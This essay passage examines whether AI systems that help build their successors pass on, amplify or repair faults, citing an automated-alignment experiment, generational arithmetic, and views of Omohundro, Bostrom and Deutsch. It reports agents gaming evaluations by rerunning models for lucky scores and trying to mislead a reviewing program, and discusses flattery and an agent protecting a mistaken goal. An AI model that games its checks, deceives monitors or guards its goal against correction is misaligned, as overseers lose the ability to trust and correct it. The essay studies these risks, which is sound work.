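A second experiment was closer to one AI system building the next. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

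This is encouraging, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten faults. The two models were also nearly equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch's index, so the result is little evidence of whether a system could repair a far more capable successor. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs would last through a long period of further reinforcement learning.

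The agents sometimes cheated, which is the kind of fault they were supposed to remove. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. One agent planned to defend a forbidden use of test material as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

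Faults that nobody has thought to test for are a harder problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a series of agents, each of which helps people align the next. Even if no agent sabotages the work and someone finds a solution, the research could contain errors that both people and agents miss, leaving everyone wrongly confident in the next agent. For instance, a developer who tested a model only for insecure code wouldn't discover that it had also started to recommend violence.

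Repairs might also fall behind gains in ability. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may appear only after a system has worked for days, which makes each test slow, while feedback on ability is easier to get. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

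### Twenty generations

Suppose each AI system in a long series builds the next, and a fault has the same chance p of surviving each generation, whatever happened before. If the fault never returns once it has gone, its chance of surviving n generations is pⁿ. The values of p below are invented. The last row assumes that a fault with a 0.99 chance of surviving by itself also has a 10% chance of being repaired in each generation, so p is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891.

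| Chance of surviving each generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.891 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Small differences in each generation become large ones over twenty, and twenty generations might not take long. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. If each counted as a generation, twenty would take roughly two years at that rate.

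But the assumption of independence is probably wrong, because a test that misses a fault once is likely to miss it again. Suppose that the tests can't detect half of all faults, and that the other half have a 20% chance of repair in each generation. The average chance of repair is still 10% at the start, but after twenty generations about 41% of the faults would remain instead of 10%. Nearly all of those would be undetectable by the tests, so the later systems would appear to have far fewer faults than they did.

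Selection could make a rare fault common. Suppose that 1% of candidate models cheat on their tests, that successors always inherit this habit, and that cheating makes a model twice as likely to become the basis for the next generation. The odds that a chosen model cheats start at 1 to 99 and double each generation. After ten generations they are 1,024 to 99, so about 91% of models cheat. If developers found a test that cheating models usually failed, selection would make cheating rarer.

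A fault can also recur without being inherited. If users reward flattery in every generation of models, a new model may learn to flatter even though its predecessor didn't. Anyone who measured only how many models flattered would mistake this for an inherited trait.

### Copied, amplified or repaired

The outcome depends partly on what kind of bug the first system had. AI systems that do research seem likely to repair many coding errors. OpenAI's staff say its agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and several teams that held sessions to help colleagues with experiments have noticed fewer people coming. An agent that compared the training code with a description of its purpose would have a good chance of spotting a reversed sign like the one that made GPT-2 write obscene text.

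An agent would be less likely to notice a specification error, because the code would match the description. The agent might even make the error worse. If the stated aim were to get users to press a thumbs-up button, for example, a better training method would produce a system that flatters them more skilfully. Goal misgeneralisation might not recur in a successor with more varied training, but it could if the training left the same things fixed.

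If Omohundro is right, a sufficiently capable agent would repair whichever of these bugs got in the way of its final goal, but would protect the goal itself even if it was a mistake. The goal's survival would then depend less on luck, because the agent could check each successor and try again if the goal had changed. But the agent would need to know how to give a successor a particular goal. Bostrom thinks this might be hard for human designers, and it could be hard for an early AI designer too. A faulty goal might then be replaced by another that neither the people nor the first system had wanted.

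Deutsch's followers would expect today's systems to pass on faults, as other software does, until somebody corrects them. They could point out that Chen and colleagues, not the agents, chose which ten faults to reduce. They would expect an AGI to treat its inherited aims as ideas it could criticise, so an original bug should tend to disappear. But Deutsch's own account of how little progress early humans made suggests this could take a long time.

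The persona selection model predicts that faults would pass from one AI system to the next largely as character traits. New models learn from text about earlier ones, so an account of one company's deceptive assistant could influence another company's model, even if the two models shared no parameters. Better examples and stories could repair the damage in the same way.

Researchers could test some of these predictions by giving a model a harmless quirk and having it help build several generations of successors, while people did the same work in a parallel series. If the quirk lasted longer in the series the model helped build, the researchers could look for the cause in the model's code, training data and choice of successors. They could then tell the model to remove the quirk. If it repaired other faults competently but kept finding ways to preserve that one, the result would support Omohundro's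 argument.
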